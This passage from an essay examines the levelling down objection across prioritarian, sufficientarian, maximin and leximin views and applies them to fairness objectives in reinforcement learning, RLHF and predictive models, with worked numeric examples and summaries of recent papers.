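The result in Harvest was less encouraging. Picking by Nash welfare made the agents more equal by reducing their production to the level of agents trained with an ordinary algorithm. The paper calls this the metric's failure mode. It probably wasn't levelling down, because Nash welfare rises whenever any agent's return rises. If a rejected setting had left some agents better off and none worse off, it would have scored higher. So at least one agent must have done better under the chosen setting than under each rejected one, assuming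 the researchers scored and compared the same returns. That gain came with a large loss of production, a trade the planner in the table would also make.

### Persson and the average value of benefits

The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians also face the levelling down objection. In A, the units that put the first person ahead have the least moral value, because they go to someone who is already well off. Levelling down removes those units, which raises the average moral value per unit. With square roots, the 14 units in A have a total value of 5.16, or 0.37 each, and the 8 units in B have a total value of 4, or 0.5 each. In this respect, B is better than A.

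Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, accepts that levelling down raises the average moral value of benefits in this example, but denies that this is a problem for prioritarians. They value the total, which falls from 5.16 to 4, and not the average. Levelling down might also raise people's average height, and that wouldn't count against prioritarianism either, because prioritarians don't think average height is valuable.

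Weber seems right about this. Anyone who valued the average for its own sake would have to welcome destitution, since two people with 0.01 each have an average value of 10 per unit. Egalitarians, however, believe inequality is bad, so they are applying a value they actually hold when they find something good about B.

Brown's version of the charge is harder to dismiss. He holds that B is better than A in some respect if their difference in that respect would make B better overall if there were no other relevant differences. Prioritarians prefer an equal distribution to an unequal one with the same total, so Brown concludes that they must call B better with respect to equality. Weber again replies that they don't value equality for its own sake.

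But prioritarians can't prove this from their rankings. According to a theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. If the ranking sums the square roots of people's welfare, that measure can be 0.68 in A, 0 in B and 0.07 in C, which gives scores of 13.32, 8 and 13.93. So Parfit's way of avoiding the claim that levelling down is better in "one respect" depends on the prioritarian's reasons, while the formula alone implies that levelling down is not better overall.

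### A careless version that does level down

Weber also shows that a loosely stated priority view can favour levelling down. "Priority" could mean multiplying a person's whole gain or loss by a weight that depends on their starting level. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by that level, and three people have 10, 4 and 4.

| Change | First person | Second person | Third person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
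| (10, 4, 4) to (4, 2, 10) | −6 × 1/10 | −2 × 1/4 | +6 × 1/4 | +0.4 |
| (4, 2, 10) to (4, 4, 4) | 0 | +2 × 1/2 | −6 × 1/10 | +0.4 |

Both changes count as improvements, but together they take 6 from the first person and leave the others where they began. This happens because the third person's 6 units count heavily when that person gains them, while poor, and lightly when that person loses them, while rich. A concave function gives the units the same value both times. With square roots, the three outcomes score 7.16, 6.58 and 6, so each change makes the outcome worse.

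An engineer could make this mistake by setting each agent's weight at the start of an episode and applying it to everything the agent gains or loses during it. Updating the weights after every small change makes the error negligible. It is safer to apply f to each agent's total before and after, and reward the difference.

### Priority by rank

On Parfit's version of the priority view, only a person's absolute level matters. The philosopher Lara Buchak gives priority to people who are worse off than others, without holding that inequality is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks how someone would value a society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, and argues that this person should be cautious and give extra weight to the worse possibilities. This gives each rank a fixed weight, as in the generalised Gini function.

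In Buchak's view, the weights reflect how much each person's welfare contributes to the good of the group. Similarly, the strength of a chain depends mostly on its weakest link, but we don't conclude that differences between links are bad in themselves. If the weights are positive, Buchak can therefore reject levelling down overall and agree with Parfit that nothing about it is good.

With rank-based weights, however, whether a change is an improvement can depend on people it doesn't affect. In an example from the encyclopedia, a change would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while leaving Rick unaffected. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, starting from the worst-off. If Rick has 70, Able is the worst-off, so Able's gain counts for 12 and Baker's loss for 10, and the change is an improvement. If Rick has 10, Able is the second-worst-off, so the same gain counts for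 only 8 and the change makes things worse. If we add up square roots instead, the change makes things worse in both cases.

Many philosophers think that Rick should be irrelevant, especially if he lives on Mars or died in ancient Egypt, but Temkin disagrees. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and thinks they should be willing to sacrifice more to do so if the planet's people are worse off than everyone else in the universe. The difference also matters in practice to designers, because a planner using a concave sum can leave out agents its decision doesn't affect, while a planner using ranks needs information about how well off they are.

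### When the outcome is uncertain

The answer is more complicated when a planner doesn't know what its choice will lead to. Suppose it can either give two people a welfare of 45 each for certain or take a gamble that gives each an even chance of 100 or 0. Each person's expected welfare under the gamble is 50.

On the ex post approach, a prioritarian planner takes the square root of each person's welfare in each possible outcome and then averages over the outcomes. The gamble scores 5 per person and the sure 45 scores 6.71, so the planner chooses the sure 45, although this lowers everyone's expected welfare. On the ex ante approach, the planner takes the square root of each person's expected welfare. The gamble then scores 7.07 and the sure 45 still scores 6.71, so the planner chooses the gamble.

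Parfit points out that an option can be worse for everyone in expectation and still be better for somebody in fact. If the coin would have given one person 100 and the other 0, we know in advance that the sure 45 will make one of them 45 better off, even though we can't say which. In that case, choosing the sure 45 isn't levelling down, though it may look like it because both people have worse prospects.

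Researchers usually report each agent's average return over many episodes, which can hide the benefit of training on the ex post score. A system trained this way might earn both agents an average of 45, where a selfish baseline earns them 50. In each episode, the system has kept an agent from getting zero, but the averages make it look as if it has made both agents worse off for nothing. The benefit is visible only in the returns from individual episodes.

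The ex ante approach has the opposite problem. It scores a coin toss that leaves one person with 100 and the other with 0 the same as a sure 50 each, so it ignores the inequality that is certain to result. No rule can avoid both problems. Suppose a coin decides which of two people gets 80 and which gets 20, and the alternative is 46 each. If the planner adds up the square roots of each person's welfare, 46 each scores higher however the coin lands (13.56 against 13.42), but it lowers both people's expected welfare from 50 to 46. The planner must either choose 46 each, which is worse for everyone in expectation, or reject it even though it is sure to turn out better by the planner's own standard.

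A planner can also be cautious only about gambles that leave people unequal. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everybody had it, which is the generalised mean, and then averages those levels.

| Scoring rule | Coin gives one person 100, the other 0 | Coin gives both 100 or both 0 | Both get 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post: square roots, then average | 5 | 5 | 6.71 |
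| Ex ante: average, then square roots | 7.07 | 7.07 | 6.71 |
| Generalised mean (p = 1/2), then average | 25 | 50 | 45 |

A planner using the generalised mean accepts the gamble when the two people will share the same fate and refuses it when they won't. The drawback is that unaffected people can again change which option is best.

### Scoring each episode or scoring the averages

Reinforcement learning researchers face the same choice under different names. *Expected scalarised returns* calculates a welfare score for each complete episode, then averages the scores. *Scalarised expected returns* averages each person's return over episodes, then calculates one score from those averages. *AETDICE* (2026) treats both in a single framework and explains that they differ when the welfare function is nonlinear. With a plain sum, both methods give the same result.

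Fan and colleagues argue for scoring each episode before averaging. In their example, one policy gives two users (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, while another always gives both slightly less than 0.5. If we average first, the first policy has the higher Nash welfare, even though its Nash welfare is 0 in every episode. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) similarly recommends judging each complete outcome before averaging when the function represents fairness or risk. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) criticises earlier work for averaging over an algorithm's randomness first, and says that welfare should be measured on the sequence of rewards that actually occurs.

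FairDICE, by contrast, maximises the welfare of expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* says this is necessary because the welfare function is nonlinear, so maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. As it stands, this isn't a good argument, because nonlinearity explains why the two methods give different results but not why we should prefer one of them.

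A better argument for averaging first is that the same people often go through many episodes. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each episode when a single run is what matters, and scoring the averages when a policy will run repeatedly and rewards accumulate. If Fan's two users face the coin toss a thousand times, they will each get about 500, and neither has much to complain about. But if a different pair of users faces it each time, the averages don't show that half of all users get nothing.

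The choice therefore depends partly on how much of someone's life we should consider. Parfit notes that some prioritarians give priority to people whose lives are going badly as a whole, and others to people who are badly off at the time. A user who goes without in one episode and does well in the next is badly off at the time, but not over their life as a whole. Still, a user who goes hungry for a whole episode may have a complaint that later abundance doesn't fully answer.

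Designers may average first because it is easier to compute, whatever they think about fairness. Fan and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when the result of every action is certain (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP). The best action can also depend on what each person has already received, so the agent has to keep track of this. For averaging first, *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for concave scores that needs roughly as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning to reach a given accuracy.

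Some designers still score each possible outcome before averaging. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that a robot's reward depend on a sum of strictly concave functions of each person's power, so that the robot doesn't concentrate power among a few people. The robot then takes expectations over the states that might follow. Because the functions are strictly increasing, the robot can't raise this reward by reducing one person's power unless someone else's increases.

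### Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think the ex post approach goes wrong even when only one person is involved. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their case, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, each equally likely, and doctors must choose a treatment before they know which.

| Treatment | If severe | If slight | Expected welfare | Average square root |
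|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

An ex post prioritarian using square roots would treat the severe impairment, although the other treatment is better for Anandi in expectation and nobody else is affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think such a prioritarian weighs her two possible futures as if they belonged to two people with competing claims. If Bernard were certain to develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, we would have good reason to favour Bernard. But Anandi can reasonably accept a risk for a larger possible gain to herself.

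Parfit replies by adding a second person. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Before we know which, we must choose between raising him to 20 if he is at 10 and raising him to 91 if he is at 80. Now suppose that Ted faces the same chances, and that exactly one of them is at 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should then help whoever is at 10, although helping whoever is at 80 would give both men a larger expected benefit. But Tom's prospects are the same in both cases. Parfit asks why the larger expected benefit should answer Tom's complaint about being left at 10 when he is alone, if it doesn't when Ted is there.

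This shows that a better gamble isn't always a sufficient justification. The two cases may still differ, because Tom's complaint could be stronger when someone else is doing far better than he is. The rule that averages generalised means fits this view. It slightly favours the larger expected benefit when Tom is alone (50.5 against 50), but favours helping the man at 10 when Ted is there (45 against 40.3). Rank weights can also treat the cases differently, since a person considered alone has no rank.

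Parfit also argues that caution is appropriate when we decide for someone who cannot tell us what they want. If Anandi were unconscious, her doctors might rightly avoid a risk that she could reasonably have chosen for herself. If she were awake and wanted to take the risk, they should respect her choice. An AI system that acts for people without asking them is more like the doctors of an unconscious patient, so its designer has some reason to prefer the ex post approach.

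Another response, from Andrew Williams, limits priority to conflicts between people and lets a single person's expected welfare settle cases like Anandi's. Weber thinks this may work, but only if priority is a principle about what people owe one another rather than about which outcomes are better. In that case, priority loses one of its advantages over egalitarianism, since Parfit thought deontic egalitarians could also avoid the levelling down objection.

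Parfit combines the two approaches. He thinks we have stronger reasons to help people the worse off they are, and also the worse their prospects are. This explains why we should toss a coin when we can save only one of two people, Jack and Jill. The ex post score is the same whether we toss a coin or just save Jack, but the coin gives Jill a chance. A designer could likewise add the ex post and ex ante scores. Each score falls if somebody loses and nobody gains, so their sum does too.

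### What counts as welfare?

These guarantees apply to whatever numbers the designer puts into the formula, so levelling down can return if the numbers already include people's dislike of being behind. Suppose we subtract 0.6 from a person's welfare for every unit by which they trail someone else. The second person in A then has 0.4 instead of 4. The sum of square roots is now 3.79 for A and still 4 for B, so the planner destroys the first person's extra 6 and records a gain of 3.6 for the second person.

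Giving more priority to the worse-off makes this worse, because the envious person now looks very badly off. The planner gains by moving from A to B if the deduction per unit is above 1 with a plain sum, above about 0.55 with square roots, or above 0.4 with Nash welfare.

For artificial agents, leaving any inequality penalty out of the measure avoids the problem. This is harder with people, who can suffer from knowing that others have more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that a person's welfare already reflects any effect that others have on it, so a prioritarian can't simply leave such suffering out. If a worse-off person feels better after a better-off person's loss, somebody has gained and the change isn't levelling down in the strict sense. But a planner might be able to relieve the distress less destructively, and it can't tell from a single welfare figure that distress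 was the problem.

Parfit denies that inequality makes people worse off when it has no effect on them, as in the divided world. By this standard, a designer may subtract for the distress that a gap causes, but not for the gap itself.

A system that learns about welfare from people's ratings can easily confuse how well off someone is with how they compare to others. Someone might give a delivery service three stars because it was slow, or because their neighbour's parcel came first. A planner that treats both ratings as measures of welfare could raise the second rating by delaying the neighbour's parcel. The designer can reduce this risk by measuring delivery times directly, or by asking people separately about their own service and how they feel about other people's.

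## Does aiming at enough for everyone, or at the highest minimum, avoid it?

A prioritarian planner counts every gain, even a gain to someone who already has plenty. A designer might prefer to ignore gains to people who have enough, or to look only at whoever has least. Neither approach penalises gaps, so neither gives a planner a reason to destroy something to close them. But a planner that ignores what the better-off have also has no reason to protect it.

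### Two ways to measure "enough"

A sufficientarian planner can add up how far people fall below a threshold and try to make the result as small as possible:

*total shortfall = sum of (threshold − welfare) over everyone below the threshold*

A sufficientarian objective can instead maximize the number of people who reach the threshold. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) use the share of the population that reaches the threshold to measure how nearly a distribution satisfies sufficientarianism. The table uses a threshold of 5 and adds maximin for comparison.

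| Score | A (10, 4) | (5, 4) | B (4, 4) | C (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest welfare | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Taking welfare from one person doesn't reduce anyone's shortfall or bring anyone up to a threshold, so levelling down never improves either sufficientarian score. But cutting the better-off person in A from 10 to 5 changes neither score. Only cuts below 5 make the outcome worse, which is why B ranks below A.

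Protection against levelling down therefore depends on where the threshold is. If it is 4, the shortfall is 0 in both A and B, and the planner has no reason to prefer A. If it is 12, the shortfall is 10 in A and 16 in B, so every unit lost adds to it, but the number of people who reach the threshold is 0 in both.

A person who is indifferent between (10, 4) and (5, 4) will probably leave things as they are. A trained agent may not, because designers often subtract a small amount from its reward for each move to discourage dawdling. Suppose this penalty is 0.01, and a delivery robot can save two moves by driving across the first person's field, which destroys 5 units of their welfare. Crossing the field raises the robot's reward by 0.02, so training reinforces it. Training would reinforce it even if the crossing destroyed 5,000 units, as long as the field's owner still had enough afterwards.

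Uncertainty helps a little. If the first person has a one in ten chance of losing 2 units to bad weather, leaving them with exactly 5 creates an expected shortfall of 0.2. A planner that accounts for this has a reason to leave them with 7, but no reason to leave them with more.

### When the headcount harms the worst-off

The headcount also ranks (5, 0) above (4.9, 3), because one person has enough in the first outcome and nobody does in the second. A planner following it would move from (4.9, 3) to (5, 0), taking 3 from the worse-off person so that the better-off one gains 0.1. Few people who want everyone to have enough would want this, though it isn't levelling down, since somebody gains and the gap grows. The shortfall score ranks the outcomes the other way, because the shortfall is 5 in the first and 2.1 in the second.

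The headcount makes sense when falling slightly short is as bad as falling far short. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a disease that one pill cures and half a pill doesn't. They also describe an example that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive but only forty are available. Giving five units each to eight people would save those eight, whereas equal shares of four would save no one. The total shortfall is 10 units either way, so minimising it would not favour either allocation.

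But that planner's mistake is to measure the resource instead of welfare. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the threshold is 5, equal shares produce a total shortfall of 50, while saving eight people produces a total shortfall of 10. The shortfall score seems better for a designer who can measure welfare directly.

Either score can hide discrimination. If 95% of people have enough, the overall figure looks good even if the other 5% all belong to the same group. Hertweck and colleagues therefore propose checking whether equal shares of each group reach the threshold, and they mention making this check a constraint as one option. That would reintroduce levelling down. If 95% of one group and 80% of another have enough, a planner could satisfy the constraint by pushing 15% of the first group below the threshold. The constraint would also be satisfied if only 1% of each group had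 enough. Requiring at least 90% of each group to have enough would protect the second group without giving the planner a reason to harm the first.

### Does anything matter above the threshold?

Frankfurt argued in 1987 that economic equality doesn't matter in itself, but that everyone having enough does. Temkin thinks most of Frankfurt's arguments don't count against egalitarianism, because egalitarians readily agree that inequality of money doesn't matter in itself. Roger Crisp extends Frankfurt's idea from money to welfare. He imagines an impartial spectator moved by compassion, and suggests that the spectator's compassion for someone ends once that person can live a sufficiently good life.

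Crisp thinks benefits to people below that threshold matter more the worse off those people are, the more of them there are, and the larger the benefits. Non-trivial benefits to them take absolute priority over benefits to people above the threshold. Nobody above the threshold has priority over anyone else above it.

Crisp illustrates this with a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people, which would raise them from 80 to 82, and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, which would raise them from 90 to 92. He would give it to the 10,000. If benefits above the threshold counted for nothing, it wouldn't matter who got the wine, or whether anyone did. Crisp can therefore say that levelling down above the threshold makes things worse, because people lose benefits that still count, whereas the shortfall score would not change.

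Absolute priority is harder to accept because it would require letting any number of people fall from 100 to the threshold if this gave one person just below it a more than trivial benefit.

The philosopher Paula Casal objects to sufficientarianism, arguing that inequality above the threshold still matters. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a government has to take 10 units for some public purpose. It could take all 10 from one person who has 100, or 1 each from ten people who have 6. Most of us would take them from the person with 100. But nobody falls below 5 either way, so the shortfall score is the same, and Crisp's spectator has no reason to prefer either option because the total loss is also the same.

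Temkin suspects that Crisp's example misleads us because it makes us think about money. A film star who earns $20 million per picture may be no better off than one who earns $1 million, in which case even an egalitarian would see no reason to favour the second. He offers a case that is clearly about welfare. His two daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every way. Andrea finds a $20 bill on her walk each week, while Becky never finds anything. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it.

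This is a convincing reply to the claim that priority stops at a threshold. But it doesn't show that levelling down is good in any way, because Becky gets the money. A prioritarian would hide the bill too. Temkin answers that prioritarians can only repeat that Becky is worse off, while egalitarians can explain that this matters because it is unfair. He also varies how well off other people are, and thinks it would be more desirable for Becky to find the money if she were the worst-off person in the world than if only Andrea were better off. Anyone who agrees has a reason to care about rank as well as absolute levels, but a planner can take account of rank without penalising gaps.

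While millions of children die of preventable causes, Temkin would rather neither group got the wine, even if the resources couldn't be used to help anyone poorer. He is inclined to think this would be better all things considered. That claim is bolder than his one about blindness, because 10,000 people would miss out on a benefit and nobody would gain. A designer who agreed with him would have a reason to choose an objective that sometimes favours levelling down.

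### Maximin and leximin

Maximin has the same problem as a threshold, except that the worst-off person's level sets the point above which nothing counts. A and B tie because the minimum in each is 4. Maximising the minimum therefore doesn't penalise a planner for taking a shortcut that destroys the first person's extra 6 units.

Maximin in effect gives zero weight to everyone who isn't worst off, so it doesn't guarantee efficiency the way positive weights do. Lee, Cho and Park point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) that a language model trained to balance several goals may miss a way to do better on a goal with zero weight without doing worse on the others.

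Leximin breaks the tie in favour of A, where the next lowest level is 10 instead of 4. With any number of people, leximin ranks a change as a loss if somebody loses and nobody gains. When we list everyone's welfare from lowest to highest before and after such a change, no position in the list rises and at least one falls. The first position where the two lists differ is therefore lower afterwards, and leximin ranks by that position.

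*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies leximin to the relative improvements that a predictive model brings to different groups. Under certain conditions, this gives a single, Pareto-optimal set of improvements. The group with the smallest improvement need not be the one with the worst results, so the method doesn't always favour the worst-off.

Leximin is awkward to use in reinforcement learning because it ranks outcomes without giving each one a score, and most algorithms need a score. It also depends on exact ties, which are rare when a system estimates welfare from noisy data. If one policy gives two people 10 and 4 and another gives them 4.001 each, leximin ranks the second higher. One person loses almost 6 units so that the other gains a thousandth of a unit, and that thousandth may be an error in the estimate. A designer can treat differences below some threshold as ties, but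 has to choose the threshold.

Hertweck and colleagues suggest averaging over the worst-off 5% of people so that a single unusual case doesn't decide the result. They also note that an auditor can check whether a threshold was met from the outcome alone, but can't tell whether a minimum of 4 is the highest possible without knowing what else was feasible.

### Maximin in language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If most of these people share the same tastes, a single reward model mainly learns those tastes.

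*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group. Each round of training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Groups with higher rewards have no influence on that round, so a group's reward can fall until it becomes the lowest and training starts to raise it.

Their objective also subtracts a penalty for differing from the original model, which can act as a tie-breaker. Suppose two versions serve the worst-off group equally well, but one serves the better-off group better and differs slightly more from the original. The version closer to the original scores higher, so the better-off group is served less well for a reason unrelated to its welfare.

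In the experiments, this did little or no harm. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play users with conflicting tastes, and measured how often it preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. The table compares maximin with whichever single-reward model did best for the majority.

| Set of preferences | Majority, single reward | Majority, maximin | Minority, single reward | Minority, maximin |
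|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.8% | 57.5% | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 55.6% | 54.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 58.1% | 57.8% | 46.7% | 55.6% |

The majority lost at most about one percentage point, and the minority gained 4 to 16. With 50 test prompts, one point is half a prompt, so these results are not good evidence that the majority lost anything.

The groups' tastes may have been easy to combine. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sharper conflict. One answer gives half the population a reward of 1 and the other half 0, a second answer does the reverse, and a compromise gives everyone 0.5. Maximin selects the compromise. Compared with either of the other answers, this lowers one half's reward and raises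 the other's, so it is a transfer.

The transfer can be very inefficient. If the compromise gave everyone only 0.1, maximin would still rank it above either half's favourite answer, although the total reward would fall by four fifths. A language model could do better by giving each favourite half the time, which would raise everyone's average reward to 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues' objective would favour this, because it uses average rewards rather than the rewards from each answer separately.

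A more serious problem arises when the worst-off group is also small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that the possible error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group has supplied. A group that supplies a hundredth as much data as another can therefore have an error about ten times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once it made up about 20% of the data. They describe the method as suboptimal for both groups when the minority is smaller.

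Maximin could level down in practice, even though its formula never favours doing so, if the minority's reward model is badly wrong. Training may then sacrifice some of what the majority wants in order to raise a score that doesn't reflect what the minority wants, so the majority loses and nobody gains. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test this directly in their main results, which cover only how well the minority did.

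Their remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and use each group's own data only for the differences. When the minority supplied 1% of the film-review data, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the true rewards. In a test on mathematics problems, the method helped minorities of up to 10% but did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority made up 15% or 20%.

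### Floors instead of parity

Designers of predictive models can use the same idea. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes minimum rate constraints, which require each group's rate to reach a floor, instead of requiring equal rates across groups. The rate might be recall, precision (the share of positive decisions that are correct) or the share of people who get a positive decision. Lowering one group's rate never helps another group reach the floor, unless the two groups compete for something.

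In the earlier cancer-screening example, the most accurate model with equal recall found 74.5% of cancers in both groups. If the hospital instead requires recall of at least 74.5% for each group, the second group's recall still rises from 70% to 74.5%, but the first group's stays at 80%. The hospital then finds 55 more cancers than it would with equal recall. It also gives up only 10 correct decisions instead of 20, because it doesn't have to change any decisions in the first group.

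Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum rates on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from US census records. They adjusted how readily a trained model gave positive decisions to each group, then kept the versions with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. When they measured fairness by demographic parity, the advantaged group's rate of positive decisions kept falling as they demanded more equality. Under a measure based on the lowest rate in any group, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together.

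Their second example used the true negative rate, the share of people who get a negative decision among those who should. Demanding equality tended to lower the advantaged group's rate, though the results were noisier. Demanding a higher minimum raised the disadvantaged group's rate until the gap had almost disappeared.

They also compared three ways of adjusting a model that gave women far fewer positive decisions than men. Ordinary demographic parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A second version raised the women's rate to the men's original rate. A third raised the women's rate only as far as ordinary parity had and left the men's rate unchanged. The cut to the men's rate under ordinary parity therefore gave women no additional positive decisions, so it was levelling down if positive decisions are what people want.

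Closing a gap by raising rates usually reduces accuracy more than closing it by ordinary parity. Over 75% of the people in the Adult dataset should get a negative decision, so a very high floor on positive decisions forces the model to make many mistakes. These results come from the training data, because results on new data were too noisy to show the pattern clearly. A floor also protects only the rate it applies to. A bank could satisfy a floor on loan approvals by lending to people who can't repay, which would not make them better off.

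### Parity with a baseline

A designer who still wants parity could also require that neither group fall below its present level. This might help in cases like the advertising simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, where one group was more expensive to advertise to and making the platform bear the cost of parity prevented harm to users.

Baselines would shift the cost of parity to the platform. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women see a job advertisement, the platform could reach parity only by showing it to at least 20 more women, and it would have to pay for the extra impressions.

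But baselines protect only what people already have. Suppose we start from A, with baselines of 10 and 4, and the planner can move to either (12, 10) or (10, 10). Parity requires (10, 10), which wastes 2 units the first person could have had. If the second person can't be raised above 6, no outcome satisfies both parity and the baselines. Like other no-harm rules, the baselines also forbid the transfer from A to C. A floor of 5 for both people would allow both that transfer and the move to (12, 10).

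### Choosing a tie-breaker

If a floor or a minimum is the main aim, the designer still has to make the rest of people's welfare count for something. A simple way is to add a small multiple of total welfare:

*score = lowest welfare + 0.01 × total welfare*

A now scores 4.14 and B scores 4.08. The first person's loss of 5 units in the field counts for 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 the robot gains by driving across it. If the penalty for each move were 0.05, the robot would gain 0.10 and destroy the crop, so the weight has to be large enough to outweigh any side benefit the agent might find. But a larger weight makes it easier to justify harming the worst-off. With a weight of 0.01, the planner would take 1 unit from the worst-off person if the others gained more than 101 units in total, and with a weight of 0.1 that threshold falls to 11.

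Another option is to maximise total welfare among the outcomes in which everyone reaches a floor. This is close to Crisp's view, and it counts welfare above the floor in full. The table compares it with the small added weight and with leximin, using a floor of 4.

| Choice | Minimum + 0.01 × total | Leximin | Floor of 4, then total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) or (5, 4) with a saving of 0.02 | (10, 4) | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
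| (10, 4) or (4.001, 4.001) | (10, 4) | (4.001, 4.001) | (10, 4) |
| (8, 6) or (12, 5) | (8, 6) | (8, 6) | (12, 5) |

All three preserve the surplus in the first row. In the second, leximin gives up nearly 6 units to gain a thousandth of a unit. In the third, the floor allows the worse-off person to lose 1 unit because the other gains 4.

A floor can also be impossible to reach. If it is 5 and only A and B are available, neither outcome meets it, and the rule no longer determines which to choose. The designer can have the planner first minimise the shortfall, then use total welfare to break ties, in which case it picks A. In training, a common approximation is to maximise total welfare minus a penalty for shortfalls, and to increase the penalty while anyone remains below the floor. This score rises whenever anybody gains, however large the penalty becomes, so it never rewards levelling down.

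Designers also have to decide how high to set the floor. *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains language models to minimise the squared distance between their rewards and a target. If the target is for every reward to reach a floor, only shortfalls count, and large ones count disproportionately. The paper proves that when the floor is close to the highest minimum any model can achieve, the trained model's lowest reward is also close to that minimum. A designer can therefore get roughly the maximin result by setting the floor at the highest level all the rewards can reach together, or set it lower and leave more room for gains to others.

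Maximising the total above the floor doesn't answer Casal's objection. With a floor of 5, the planner would choose (96, 5) over (50, 50) because the total is higher by 1. If the designer instead maximises the sum of square roots above the floor, the planner chooses (50, 50) and still has a reason to preserve every unit anyone has.
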